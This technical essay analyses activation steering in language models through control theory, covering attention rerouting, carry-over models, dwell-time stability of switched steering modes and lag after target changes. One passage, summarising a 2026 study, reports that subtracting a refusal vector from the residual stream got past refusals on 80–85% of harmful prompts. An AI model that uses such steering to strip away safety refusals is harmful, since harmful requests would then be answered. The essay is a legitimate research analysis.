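Sparse edits can still ruin a long answer. *VERS* also tests the reversed vector, which adds doubt. At full strength, it added about 195 doubtful paragraphs per answer, while unsteered answers had fewer than 30. Answers became more than three times as long, and 55% hit the token limit, compared with 0.75% without steering. Longer answers had more paragraph breaks, and every break triggered another edit. The text channel probably caused most of this damage, although nobody replayed these answers to check.

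### Where a head reads and what it reads

An edit can change which tokens an attention head attends to, by altering how queries match keys, or what information the head takes from those tokens, by altering the values. Two 2026 papers seem to conflict on which of these effects matters.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, blame altered matching for the loss of ability that often comes with steering. They study query-space steering, which adds a vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, to the query q instead of the residual stream. The unnormalised weight of token j then gains a factor of

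exp(λ r · kⱼ / √d)

This factor cancels if it is the same for every token. Otherwise, attention moves towards the tokens whose keys align with r. Luo and colleagues call this *attention rerouting*.

In their data, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens usually received 80% of a head's attention. Suppose steering raises the softmax exponents of the other tokens by 1 relative to these. The other tokens' combined weight grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, and the share of the tokens that had received 80% falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.54), or about 60%. In one example, a steered model wrote that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

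Their remedy, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes the parts of r that move attention from the important tokens to the rest, but only in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems was 75.2% without steering, 22.5% with ordinary query steering and 66.6% with SKOP. SKOP kept nearly all of the intended gain in truthfulness, scoring 65.9, compared with 66.1 for ordinary query steering and 46.1 without steering. Query steering works only by rerouting attention, so SKOP cannot remove all rerouting. When Luo and colleagues removed even the directions that account for 20% of the variation in keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

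In another test, with longer inputs, the model had to find a fact hidden in the text while a steering vector made it put its answer in quotation marks.

| Length of input (tokens) | 1K | 4K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact found, no steering | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Fact found, query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Fact found, SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| Quotation marks, query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
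| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

As the input grew, ordinary query steering became less effective and the model got worse at finding the fact. SKOP slowed both declines. A longer input contains more irrelevant tokens that a shifted query can match, so these declines could occur even if the effects of earlier edits don't accumulate. The test covers one model and one formatting instruction.

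Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that steering a model to refuse requests, or to stop refusing them, depends little on changes to attention weights. They added a refusal vector to the residual stream of three models, or subtracted it, at every prompt and output token. At each step, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and then ran it with steering using the saved weights. This reduced steering success by 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors in the same way reduced it by 64.00%.

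Subtracting the vector to get past refusals, for example, worked on 80–85% of harmful prompts. The rate fell to 70–74% with frozen attention weights and to only 6–33% with frozen values.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Luo and colleagues edit queries and explain a loss of ability. Cheng and colleagues edit the residual stream, which feeds queries, keys, values and the other parts of each layer, and explain why the target behaviour appears. Residual-stream steering could produce refusals through the values and also damage reasoning by changing how queries match keys.

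In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, adding ordinary steering vectors to the residual stream at every layer cut accuracy on the same maths problems from 75.2% to 14.0%. It is unclear whether rerouting caused that loss. In the abstract on the conference website, Luo and colleagues attribute the damage from activation steering in general to rerouting, but the full paper limits the claim to query-space steering. A direct test would repeat the freezing experiment of Cheng and colleagues and score maths and retrieval instead of refusal. If accuracy recovered with frozen attention weights, rerouting would be the cause of this loss too.

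If other behaviours work like refusal, the target behaviour persists over a long answer mainly through cached values, whose combined effect levels off. Edited keys could still make later tokens attend to the wrong parts of the conversation. Queries are not cached, so query steering can persist only through its changes to higher layers and the text.

### A one-variable model of carry-over

A simple model is enough to show when carry-over is harmless and when it causes trouble. It follows one number, the alignment score, from token to token:

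next score = φ × current score + (1 − φ) × resting level + g × steering + noise

The *carry-over* φ is the share of the current score that persists to the next token. The resting level is where the score settles without steering. Steering is the strength α at the current token, or 0 when it is off, and the *response* g is how far one steered token moves the next token's score. The score must be read just before each token's edit so that the measurement excludes the direct push of αv.

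Suppose φ = 0.9, the resting level is 2 and g = 0.15. One steered token with α = 1 raises the next score to 2.15. The extra 0.15 then shrinks by a tenth per token, so half of it is gone after about seven more. If the code steers every token, the scores run 2.15, 2.29, 2.41 and so on, because each new push adds to what remains of the earlier ones. They approach

limit = resting level + gα / (1 − φ)

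which is 3.5 here. With φ = 0.99 and the same g, the limit is 17. A small change in carry-over can therefore turn a mild setting into a severe one, even though α is the same. At φ = 1 nothing fades, and the score climbs for as long as steering continues. A negative φ makes the score alternate above and below its limit. Feedback gates extend the model by making the steering term depend on the score itself.

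Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted an equation of this form to unsteered conversations, with one step per turn. Over eight turns, they asked models to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. Their variable was the divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, and they fitted

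change = a + b × current divergence + noise

In the notation used here, φ = 1 + b and the resting level is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders of the rules, b was −1.43, which gives φ = −0.43 and a resting level of 20.4. Across all models and conditions, φ ranged from −1.44 to 0.04.

Values of b near −1 mostly indicate that little carries over between turns, because b is −1 when each turn is an independent draw around a fixed average. Dongre and colleagues instead interpret the negative values as a force that pulls the conversation back towards an equilibrium. The φ value of −1.44 would imply swings that grow without limit, but it comes from a run with reminders at two fixed turns, which this equation doesn't represent, and eight turns provide only seven changes to fit.

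Carry-over can be weak between turns even when it is strong between tokens. If φ is 0.99 per token, a disturbance shrinks by only 1% at each token, yet only 5% of it remains after a 300-token reply. The turn-level values from Dongre and colleagues therefore cannot be used as a token-level φ, which has to be estimated from steered text.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- It follows a single score. An assistant with three vectors needs three, along with the overlaps between them.
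- It remembers only the current token. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, an edit with almost no effect on factual answers mattered when a later question asked about it.
- Its resting level is constant. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language model played the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. Its projection onto a "user role" direction fell as the turns went by, without any steering.
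- Its response g is the same at every strength, whereas real steering has a useful range beyond which more strength stops helping.
- It treats noise as small random variation, although a single word such as "Sorry" can redirect a whole reply.
- It contains neither coherence nor a count of earlier edits. The score can sit steadily at its limit while the text falls apart, so compounding needs a separate variable.
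- It has no place for the switching rule's memory, which also needs a variable of its own.

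## When switching between stable modes becomes unstable

The one-variable model describes steering as a push on a score that otherwise settles at a fixed rate. An assistant with three vectors has three scores, which may influence one another, and each mode may carry them from one token to the next differently. In general, a system's state can grow without limit when the system alternates between two modes, even if each mode is stable on its own. Vectors that each behave well alone may therefore behave badly in a conversation that alternates between them. Whether steering can fail this way depends mostly on whether changing the vector changes only the push or also how scores carry over between tokens.

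### Switched systems

Control theorists have a name for a system like this. Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, define a switched system as a family of subsystems plus a rule that governs the switching between them. Their subsystems run in continuous time, whereas text advances one token at a time. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give versions of the main results that count time in steps. For linear modes, such a system is

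xₜ₊₁ = Aₖxₜ, with k = σ(t)

The state xₜ lists how far each alignment score is from its resting level at token t, and the matrix Aₖ maps those deviations to their values at the next token under mode k. The switching rule σ is the same as before. This version leaves out the pushes from the steering vectors, which come back later.

A mode is *stable* if every deviation shrinks to zero when the system stays in that mode forever. For a matrix, this means that all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn.)

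Liberzon and Morse ask whether a system is stable under every switching pattern, if not, which kinds of pattern keep it stable, and how to construct a pattern that makes it stable. The answers matter differently for different steering rules because a gate that decides at every token can produce almost any pattern, while a rule that chooses once per reply can produce only slow ones.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

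Take two scores, caution and support, and two invented modes:

A₁ = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]]

A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [1, 0.5]]

Each pair of inner brackets is one row. Mode 1 halves both deviations at every token and adds the old support deviation to the caution deviation. Mode 2 also halves both, but adds the old caution deviation to the support deviation. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so each mode is stable on its own.

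The table compares staying in mode 1 with alternating between the modes at every token. Both cases start with a support deviation of 1 and no caution deviation.

| Token | Mode 1 only (caution, support) | Length | Alternating (caution, support) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (1, 0.25) | 1.03 | (0.5, 1.25) | 1.35 |
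| 3 | (0.75, 0.13) | 0.76 | (1.5, 0.63) | 1.63 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.06) | 0.50 | (0.75, 1.81) | 1.96 |
| 6 | (0.19, 0.02) | 0.19 | (1.09, 2.64) | 2.86 |

One token in mode 1 followed by one in mode 2 has the same effect as the single matrix

A₂A₁ = [[0.25, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]]

Its eigenvalues are about 1.46 and 0.04, so a deviation along one direction grows by 46% with every pair of tokens. After 100 tokens, it is about 150 million times its original size.

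The instability arises because each mode can temporarily enlarge the state before its decay takes over. A single token in mode 1 can lengthen a state by up to 21%. If the system stays in that mode, the halving soon outweighs this growth. Alternating switches modes during each rise, so the enlarged caution deviation passes to the mode that copies it into support.

Staying longer in each mode before switching removes the instability. A stay in one mode can multiply the length of a state by at most 1.21 after one token, 1.06 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.51 after four. Two tokens in each mode are still too few, because a state in the worst direction grows by 12% over each four-token cycle. If every stay lasts at least three tokens, each one shrinks every state by at least 23%, so the system is stable.

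A clock or an unlucky sequence of messages could produce the bad switching pattern, but the state can also produce it by triggering the switches. Course slides from TU Delft give an example with two continuous-time modes, each of which spirals in to zero on its own. The system uses one matrix when the state's two numbers have opposite signs and the other when they have the same sign. Under this rule, the state spirals outwards, and its length roughly triples with every quarter-turn. If the two matrices are swapped, the state shrinks to about 30% of its length with every quarter-turn. The modes are the same in both cases, so stability depends on the switching rule as well as on the modes. A gate that reads the scores it affects could therefore settle into a harmful pattern with no outside trigger.

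### Finding a quantity that always falls

Checking every possible switching pattern is hopeless, so the usual proof looks for a single number that falls at every step. A *Lyapunov function* V(x), named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is zero when there is no deviation and positive otherwise, and it decreases as the system runs. Here it must fall by at least a fraction λ at every token:

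V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − λ)V(xₜ)

For mode 1, V₁ = caution² + 8 × support² works with λ = 0.5. It weights support heavily because a support deviation adds to caution at the next step. Half of the old V₁ minus the new V₁ equals (0.5 × caution − support)², which is never negative, so the new V₁ is at most half the old one. For mode 2, the same holds for the mirror image, V₂ = 8 × caution² + support².

If the same function decreases in every mode, it is a *common Lyapunov function*, and no switching pattern can make the system diverge. The pair above cannot have one, because alternating makes it diverge. Lin and Antsaklis also give the converse for linear modes, that a system stable under every switching pattern always has a common Lyapunov function, though not necessarily one built from squares like V₁. They describe two modes that are stable under every pattern but have no common Lyapunov function of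 that form, so failing to find one is not evidence that switching can make a system diverge.

Some families of modes remain stable however they are switched. If the order of the matrices never matters, so that A₁A₂ = A₂A₁, any sequence of tokens gives the same result as all the mode 1 tokens followed by all the mode 2 tokens. Each block shrinks the state if it is long enough, so a long enough sequence does too. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of switched systems* that a weaker algebraic condition guarantees a common Lyapunov function. This condition covers modes in which influence always runs in the same direction, for instance if support can add to caution in every mode but caution never adds to support. The invented pair fails because switching creates a feedback loop between the two scores that neither mode contains alone.

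### How long each stay must be

A *dwell time* is a minimum length for every stay in a mode. This is often stricter than it needs to be, because an occasional quick switch does little harm if long stays make up for it. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed the requirement in 1999. A switching pattern has an *average dwell time* of τ if the number of switches N in any stretch of T tokens satisfies

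N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

The constant N₀, called the chatter bound, allows a limited burst of extra switches. Dwell time and average dwell time can be very different, as the paragraph-break steering in *VERS* shows. It switches on for only one token at a time, so its dwell time is one token. But it edits only one token in every 20 to 33, and each edit involves two switches, so its average dwell time is roughly 10 to 17 tokens.

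Hespanha and Morse proved that any finite collection of stable linear modes stays stable if the average dwell time is long enough. The argument balances decay within stays against jumps at switches. Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, and the active one shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − λ at each token. At a switch, the state itself does not jump, but the function that measures it changes, and the new function may give a value up to μ times as large as the old one. After T tokens and N switches,

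V(x_T) ≤ μᴺ(1 − λ)ᵀV(x₀)

Replacing N by its largest permitted value, N₀ + T/τ, gives

V(x_T) ≤ μ^N₀ × [μ^(1/τ) × (1 − λ)]ᵀ × V(x₀)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if the part in square brackets is below 1, which means that

τ > ln μ / −ln(1 − λ)

If a switch can multiply V by μ = 4 and V falls by 10% per token, the average stay must exceed about 13 tokens. After 13 tokens, about 25.4% of V is left, so a switch can raise it to slightly more than its original value. After 14 tokens, a switch can raise it to only 92% of that value. For the caution and support pair, μ is 8 and λ is 0.5, so the average stay must exceed ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 tokens. The bound is unusually tight here, since the system diverges when every stay is two tokens but not when every stay is three.

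In most systems, the bound is less exact. It guarantees stability above the threshold but does not prove instability below it, and the threshold depends on the choice of Lyapunov functions. The chatter bound N₀ also matters more in practice than in the theorem. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 3, a burst of switches could multiply V by 64 before decay brings it back down. If V is quadratic in the deviation, the deviation could grow eightfold even though the system is stable.

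*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) constructs an example in which a certain bound guarantees stability when every stay in a mode meets it, but not when the stays only average that length. If a developer has tested a steering rule with stays of at least 50 tokens, a rule that averages 50 tokens with occasional short bursts needs a separate test.

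For steering, a larger gap in the classical theory is that it usually assumes every mode has the same resting point. Steering vectors are meant to create different resting points. For example, the caution vector should keep the caution score high, while the technical vector should let it fall. *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* (Veer and Poulakakis, 2018) addresses this case, which arises in walking robots that switch between gaits. It covers nonlinear modes that run in discrete steps with bounded disturbances. The state eventually enters and stays in a bounded region containing all the resting points if each mode is stable on its own, the Lyapunov functions of different modes stay comparable far from the resting points, and the average dwell time is long enough.

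The region grows with the size of the disturbances, but even without disturbances it is larger than a point, because the state keeps moving between targets. A state that starts inside the region can also leave it for a while before it returns to stay. Stability here therefore means staying near a set of targets. The section "How long the old target lingers after a switch" covers the time each move takes.

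### A dwell-time bound for AI agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this theory to AI agents that control a physical system. Such an agent may switch between control strategies, adjust their parameters, call tools and revise its own goals while it runs. Eslami and Yu treat all these choices as parts of one feedback loop. For switching combined with adjustment, their condition on the average dwell time is

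τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

Here ν, like μ above, is the factor by which a switch can raise the Lyapunov function. The decay rate γ is the continuous-time counterpart of −ln(1 − λ), and Lρ is the part of that decay lost to parameter adjustment. An agent that adjusts its parameters faster must therefore switch less often. Delays reduce the same decay margin, so an agent that takes longer to reason or call a tool must also switch less often.

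They also show how a rule can guarantee a minimum stay without a timer. If the rule switches to one mode at a high threshold and back only at a lower one, the score must cross the gap between switches, which takes time. For steering, if the score can move by at most 0.2 per token and the thresholds are 2.6 apart, every stay lasts at least 13 tokens, one fewer than the example with μ = 4 requires.

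All of their evidence comes from simulated systems, mostly with two state variables, and they did not test a language model. With no delay or adjustment, their formula gives a threshold of 1.30 seconds. They put the simulated boundary at about 1.2 seconds in one place and about 1.35 in another. If 1.35 is right, some stays just over 1.30 seconds were unstable even though the theorem guarantees they are safe, so the constants they put into the formula must be wrong. They took γ from an eigenvalue, which gives the long-run rate of decay, but the theorem needs a rate at which the Lyapunov function falls at every moment. The caution and support pair grew at first despite an eigenvalue of 0.5.

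Eslami and Yu test all the mechanisms together by comparing one stable setting with one unstable setting. In the unstable setting, adjusting parameters reduces the stability margin by 2.8 and switching reduces it by 1.97, but the total margin is only 0.609. Either reduction alone exceeds the margin, so this case gives little evidence about how the mechanisms interact. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for a large language model. Their theorems also assume that all modes converge to the same point, which is not true when steering towards different behaviours. The paper is useful for steering because it identifies what to measure, but it does not give a figure in tokens.

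### Why adding a vector should be safe

Ordinary activation steering may not need a dwell time at all. The argument extends the one-variable model to several scores:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + bₖ + wₜ, with k = σ(t)

Here bₖ is the push from mode k, and wₜ is everything else that changes the scores, such as the user's messages and random word choices. The matrix A has no subscript because it is the same in every mode. The argument has three premises.

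1. *Switching changes only the push.* The code adds the same vector αₖvₖ whatever the current activation is. This changes bₖ but not A.
2. *The shared matrix contracts.* For some way of measuring the size of a state, written ‖x‖, the matrix leaves at most a share φ of it after one token, with φ below 1. Every stable matrix has such a measure. For A₁, it is the square root of V₁.
3. *The pushes and disturbances have a maximum size.* No push is larger than b and no disturbance larger than w, by the same measure.

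One token can then leave at most φ‖xₜ‖ + b + w. Applying this repeatedly gives

‖xₜ‖ ≤ φᵗ‖x₀‖ + (b + w) / (1 − φ)

This bound does not depend on the switching rule, so it holds whether the mode changes once per reply, at every token or in response to its own effects. The scores can't diverge, although they may still fluctuate within the bound.

With φ = 0.9, pushes of at most 0.15 and disturbances of at most 0.05, the deviation from the resting level is at most 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, plus a remnant of the starting deviation that keeps shrinking. With φ = 0.99, the limit rises to 20. The scores still do not diverge, but this limit may be too loose to help the daughter waiting for advice about blood thinners.

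For a single score with a φ between 0 and 1, the next score is a weighted average of the current score and the active mode's target, plus any disturbance. Without disturbances, switching can never push the score beyond the highest or lowest target. If one mode aims for 3.5 and another for 0.5, alternating them at every token with φ = 0.9 soon keeps the score within 0.08 of 2. The score remains stable, but the steering fails because rapid switching mostly cancels it out.

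With negative carry-over, the general bound still holds, but the score is no longer guaranteed to stay between the targets. If we take the φ of −0.43 from Dongre and colleagues at face value, alternating the modes every turn would make the score swing about 2.5 times as far from the midpoint as either target is.

Hespanha and Morse show that if a switched linear system without inputs is stable at a uniform rate over a class of switching patterns, then bounded inputs produce only bounded deviations over that class. Different pushes alone therefore cannot create the instability in the caution and support example, which requires different matrices.

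### Steering that changes the matrix

Some steering methods do more than add a fixed vector. In DSAS, the graded gates make part of the edit depend on the state, which changes how deviations carry over (see "Letting the steering strength vary"). The method of Ogasawara and colleagues also does this, because it removes however much of a vector the activation already contains. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.6, removing one while keeping the amount of the other fixed can lengthen the activation by up to 25%, though this does not make the method unstable. Two modes that remove different vectors no longer share a matrix, so the argument above does not cover them.

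Even a fixed vector can change how deviations carry over, because a neural network is not linear. Suppose a single score follows an invented curved rule:

next score = 0.2 × score² + push

With a push of 0.3, the score settles at about 0.32, where the slope of the curve is 0.13, so about 13% of a small deviation carries over to the next token. A push of 1.2 moves the resting level to 2, where the slope is 0.8. Both modes add a constant, but the carry-over is about six times larger with the stronger push. Above a push of 1.25, the rule has no resting level and the score grows without limit. A real network would not follow this curve so far, but its local behaviour may vary in the same way. A strong caution vector could move the activations to a region where the support score starts to affect the caution score, and a strong support vector could move them to one where the caution score starts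 to affect the support score. The two local matrices might then resemble the unstable pair.

A stronger second premise removes this problem. It replaces the single contracting matrix with a requirement that the network's response bring any two states closer together by at least a factor φ, wherever steering can take them. Adding the same vector to both states doesn't change the distance between them, so the original argument holds. This premise is much harder to satisfy than stability near one resting point.

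Word choice makes the stability argument even harder to apply. Two nearly identical activations may lead to different words, as when only one continuation opens with "Sorry", and the continuations can then move far apart in a single token. This could not happen if nearby states always moved closer together. The argument can hold between these choices or on average, but not exactly at every token.

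None of the steering experiments described so far estimated a separate carry-over matrix for each mode. One could do so by recording the three scores just before each edit, across many steered answers, and fitting a matrix for each mode that predicts the next scores from the current ones. If the matrices for caution and support were nearly the same, the simple argument would be fairly reliable. If they differed, multiplying them in various orders would show which switching patterns could become unstable.

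A more direct test would alternate two vectors every 1, 3, 10 and 30 tokens, keeping each vector active half the time. Instability like that in the two-matrix example should cause growing swings at short stays that disappear at longer ones. Regular alternation is a sensible pattern to test because Boarotto and Sigalotti (2019), in *Dwell-Time Control Sets and Applications to the Stability Analysis*, proved for linear systems in continuous time that repeating patterns can produce growth arbitrarily close to the fastest that a given dwell time allows. But the worst repeating pattern may be more complicated than equal stays, so passing this test would not show that every other schedule is stable.

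### A cache that keeps growing

The argument so far assumes that the system's state depends only on its state one token earlier. A language model also reads a cache that grows with each token, so its full state has no fixed size. The theory for delayed systems does not obviously help, because Eslami and Yu's bound requires a maximum delay and attention can reach back to the start of a conversation. With the constants from their simulation, the bound gives no guarantee once the delay exceeds about 0.24 seconds.

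The shared-matrix argument can cope with a long memory, under a condition on its total weight. Let each new score depend on all the earlier ones:

next deviation = φ₁ × latest deviation + φ₂ × the one before + … + push + disturbance

If the sizes of the weights φ₁, φ₂, … add up to at most φ, and φ is below 1, then the earlier scores together contribute at most φ times the largest deviation so far. The deviation therefore never exceeds (b + w) / (1 − φ), unless it started above that level. This bound holds under any switching pattern, no matter how many tokens are generated or cached.

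The speed of recovery depends on how far back the memory reaches. With a one-token memory, a disturbance shrinks by a fixed percentage per token, but a small weight on a distant token can bring an old deviation back many tokens later, much as a late question did in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

The total weight may stay moderate because attention averages its inputs, but later layers can amplify that average, and the generated text also adds to the weight. If the total weight rises with the length of the text, a rule that is guaranteed to be stable early in a conversation could lose that guarantee later, even if the vectors and switching pattern stay the same.

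### What "unstable" can mean in a finite text

Activations in a real transformer can't grow without limit. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward block, so each block can add only a limited amount. The number of blocks and the size of the steering vector are also finite, so the total is too. If the caution and support pair ran inside such a network, the growth would level off at some ceiling, and the scores would keep swinging near it.

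The scores therefore need to stay within the range where the steering works and the text stays coherent, but only until the text ends. A proof of stability does not guarantee this, because a stable system with a limit of 20 may spend the whole conversation outside a useful range of 3. A slightly unstable system may finish its answer long before its scores leave that range.

Checking each mode separately can guarantee that the score stays in the useful range. *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs* (Tan and Platzer, 2021) proves that, in continuous-time systems, states that start in a region stay there under arbitrary switching if and only if they stay there under each mode alone. The curved rule with pushes of 0.3 and 1.2 has such a region, from 0.32 to 2. Either push takes any score in that range to another score in the range, so no switching pattern can move the score out of it, even though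 the two modes have very different carry-over.

The check has to cover every state in the region. Ordinary steering tests do not, because they usually start each mode from unsteered text. After a switch, the new mode starts from text that another vector has shaped, which may put the model in a state that the new mode would never reach alone. In the two-matrix example, a circle around zero fails the check because a single token in mode 1 can move a state outside it.

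The longer the generation, the smaller an instability can be and still matter. Suppose a deviation starts at 0.1 and the useful range ends at 3. In the worst direction, alternating the caution and support modes at every token takes the deviation past that limit in about 18 tokens, which any short test would reveal. If the deviation instead grows by 0.1% per token, it takes about 3,400 tokens to reach the limit. After a 300-token test it would have risen only to 0.135, which is easy to mistake for noise, but it would leave the useful range before the end of a 4,000-token answer.

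## How long the old target lingers after a switch

If switches come too close together, the alignment scores never reach the active vector's resting point, so even a stable assistant can spend much of a conversation between targets.

### Arriving before the next switch

A dwell time can keep a system from diverging and, when there are several resting points, can also guarantee that the system gets close to each target before leaving it. In *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval*, Makarenkov and Phung (2017) derived a bound on the dwell time that guarantees this. They had walking robots in mind, which have separate modes for turning left, walking straight and turning right.

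Draw a small region around each target, and suppose the state starts in the region around the old one. If every stay lasts at least T, the state will be inside the current target's region at every switch. When the squared distance to the active target works as a Lyapunov function in every mode, their formula becomes

T = (2/k) × ln(1 + D/r)

where D is the distance between the targets, r is the radius of the regions and k is the rate at which the squared distance shrinks. In their example, k = 2, D = 0.71 and r = 0.22, which gives T = 1.43 units of time. In a simulation, a state that started just outside the first region missed the second, although it reached the third on time.

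Because of the logarithm, distant targets and tight tolerances add little time, while halving the rate k doubles T. Makarenkov and Phung also proved that, for small enough regions, stopping at an intermediate target increases the bound. In their example, the bound is 1.99 for the direct trip between the outer targets and 2.85 with a stop in the middle.

*Dwell time for local stability of switched systems* (2017), by the same authors, applies the idea to a nerve cell whose input current switches on and off. The formula gave a minimum stay of 35.6 time units. In simulations, the cell's state reached both regions when the current switched every 35.7 units but missed them when it switched every 32, so the bound was close to the true limit.

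### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Take the one-variable carry-over model with φ = 0.9 and two modes, one with its target at +2 and the other at −2. If the score has settled at +2 when the mode changes, its distance from the new target after n tokens is

distance = 4 × 0.9ⁿ

The score stays above zero for the first six tokens and comes within 0.2 of −2 after 29. A minimum stay of 29 tokens is also long enough if the score starts anywhere within 0.2 of the old target.

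If the rule instead moves the score toward 0 first, perhaps by turning steering off, and waits until it is within 0.2 of 0, that stage takes 22 tokens. The rest of the change takes another 23, for a total of 45 tokens instead of 29.

Now let the rule switch every N tokens. The score settles into a regular swing between +A and −A. A stay that starts at +A ends at −A, so −A = −2 + (A + 2)φᴺ, which gives

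A = 2 × (1 − φᴺ) / (1 + φᴺ)

| Tokens per stay | Score at the end of a stay | Average score during a stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.11 | ±0.11 |
| 10 | ±0.97 | ±0.26 |
| 29 | ±1.82 | ±0.87 |
| 100 | ±2.00 | ±1.64 |
| 300 | ±2.00 | ±1.88 |

When each target is held for 10 tokens, the score swings about half as far as intended and averages 13% of the target. Even when each target is held for 29 tokens, the score ends close to the target but averages less than half of it. To keep most of the text near the target, each target has to be held for several times the settling time.

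The scores in the table exclude the direct push αv, which changes as soon as the vector does. Only the part carried over from earlier tokens lags, so the text may change sooner than the scores do. The settling time would also rise with φ, from 5 tokens at φ = 0.5 to about 300 at φ = 0.99.

### Lag and instability

Nothing in this example is unstable. The swings stay the same size however long the text runs.

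Switching targets more often can help distinguish lag from instability, because lag makes the swings shrink towards the midpoint, while instability can make them grow from one cycle to the next.

A developer who mistakes lag for weak steering might raise the strength. Doubling both targets to ±4 would bring the 10-token swings up to ±1.93, close to the intended ±2. But if one vector then stayed on for 100 tokens, the score would settle at 4, twice the intended value. A strength tuned under rapid switching may therefore be too high for a long reply in a single mode.

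### A changing target in one long text

No published experiment appears to alternate several category vectors within one long generation and measure how long each change takes. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* comes closest, but it uses a single vector to steer the text towards calm or storm. One of its authors, a literary artist, rated all 529 paragraphs of Conrad's novella for storminess. These ratings served as a changing target for Llama-3.2-3B, which generated 150 tokens at a time with its own recent output as context. The runs lasted from 32 to 8,464 passages.

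Static steering chooses the layer and strength from the target alone. With this method, the storminess of the text had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the target, compared with 0.36 for prompting for the right wind force. An adaptive method reached 0.96 by generating eight versions of each passage and keeping the one closest to the target. That result is weak evidence about lag, because the method could discard the versions that lagged.

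The static result is more informative because its correlation barely varied between runs (a standard deviation of 0.02), even though the fastest runs fit the whole story into 32 passages and the slowest held each rating for 16 passages. The correlation was also similar whether the model could read its last 10 passages or its last 100. If old text had delayed each change by several passages, the fast runs should have followed the target much less closely, so most of each change probably happened within a passage or two. Measuring every 150 tokens can't distinguish a lag of 10 tokens from one of 100.

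In a separate test of single continuations, steering moved the text from calm to storm more easily than from storm to calm. The worked example uses the same φ in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this difference. If the return to calm is also slower in long texts, equal time in each mode would leave the text stormier on average than intended. An assistant might likewise become alarmed faster than it calms down.

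### Changing style in mid-conversation

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of style over whole conversations. Its method, also called Memory Inception, converts a written description of a style into extra keys and values that selected attention heads can use alongside the ordinary cache. When the target changes, the code can replace these entries without editing the transcript. The paper compared this method with a written instruction and with Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA).

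They wrote 34 scenarios and ran each at 8, 16 and 24 turns in two versions, for 204 conversations. At turn 5, 9 or 13, the user asks for a different style, for example "Be more anxious, worried, and uncertain from here on." GPT-4o-mini rated every later reply for both the new style and the old one. The shift score is the new-style rating minus the old-style rating.

| Method | Qwen3-30B, overall score | Qwen3-30B, average of the breakdown | Llama-3.1-8B, overall score |
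|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not given | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| Instruction fixed at the start | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| Instruction replaced at the shift | not given | 0.84 | not given |
| CAA | 0.53 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Memory Inception | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.52 |

Liu and colleagues report that Memory Inception beats CAA overall on Qwen3. But CAA is slightly ahead in a simple average of their scores for 18 combinations of style change and length, and it scores better in 10 of them. Unequal group sizes are unlikely to explain so large a gap between the overall result and the simple average, so the claimed lead is doubtful.

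The comparison with prompting is also unfair to prompting, because the main condition does not allow a new instruction at the shift. When Liu and colleagues did replace the instruction, prompting did about as well as either form of steering. Memory Inception also produced lower-quality replies than CAA, scoring 7.75 out of 10 against 8.44 on Qwen3 and 7.00 against 7.34 on Llama.

Much of the shift happened without steering, because the user had asked for it. On Llama, the unsteered model scored 1.11, and CAA added only 0.44. The scores average all the replies after the shift, so they can't show whether the first reply lagged behind the rest.

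The model had written 4, 8 or 12 replies before the request, which allows a rough test of whether more old text causes more lag. CAA scored 1.40, 1.83 and 1.38 on Llama at the three lengths, with no steady decline. Some changes on Qwen3 scored below zero, so the old style still rated higher than the new one. CAA, for example, scored −0.30 on the change from warm to assertive in the longest conversations. In another test in the paper, unsteered Qwen3 replies rated about 8.6 for warmth and 7.9 for assertiveness, so a negative difference may be normal for this pair and isn't necessarily residue.

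In that other test, the conversation followed 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 tokens of assistant text in the opposite style, and each method had to hold the target style throughout. The table shows how well the target style persisted, rated from 1 to 10 and averaged over the six styles.

| Model and length of opposite-style text | No steering | Instruction | CAA | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
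| Qwen3-30B, 8,000 tokens | 6.78 | 7.11 | 6.86 | 7.10 |
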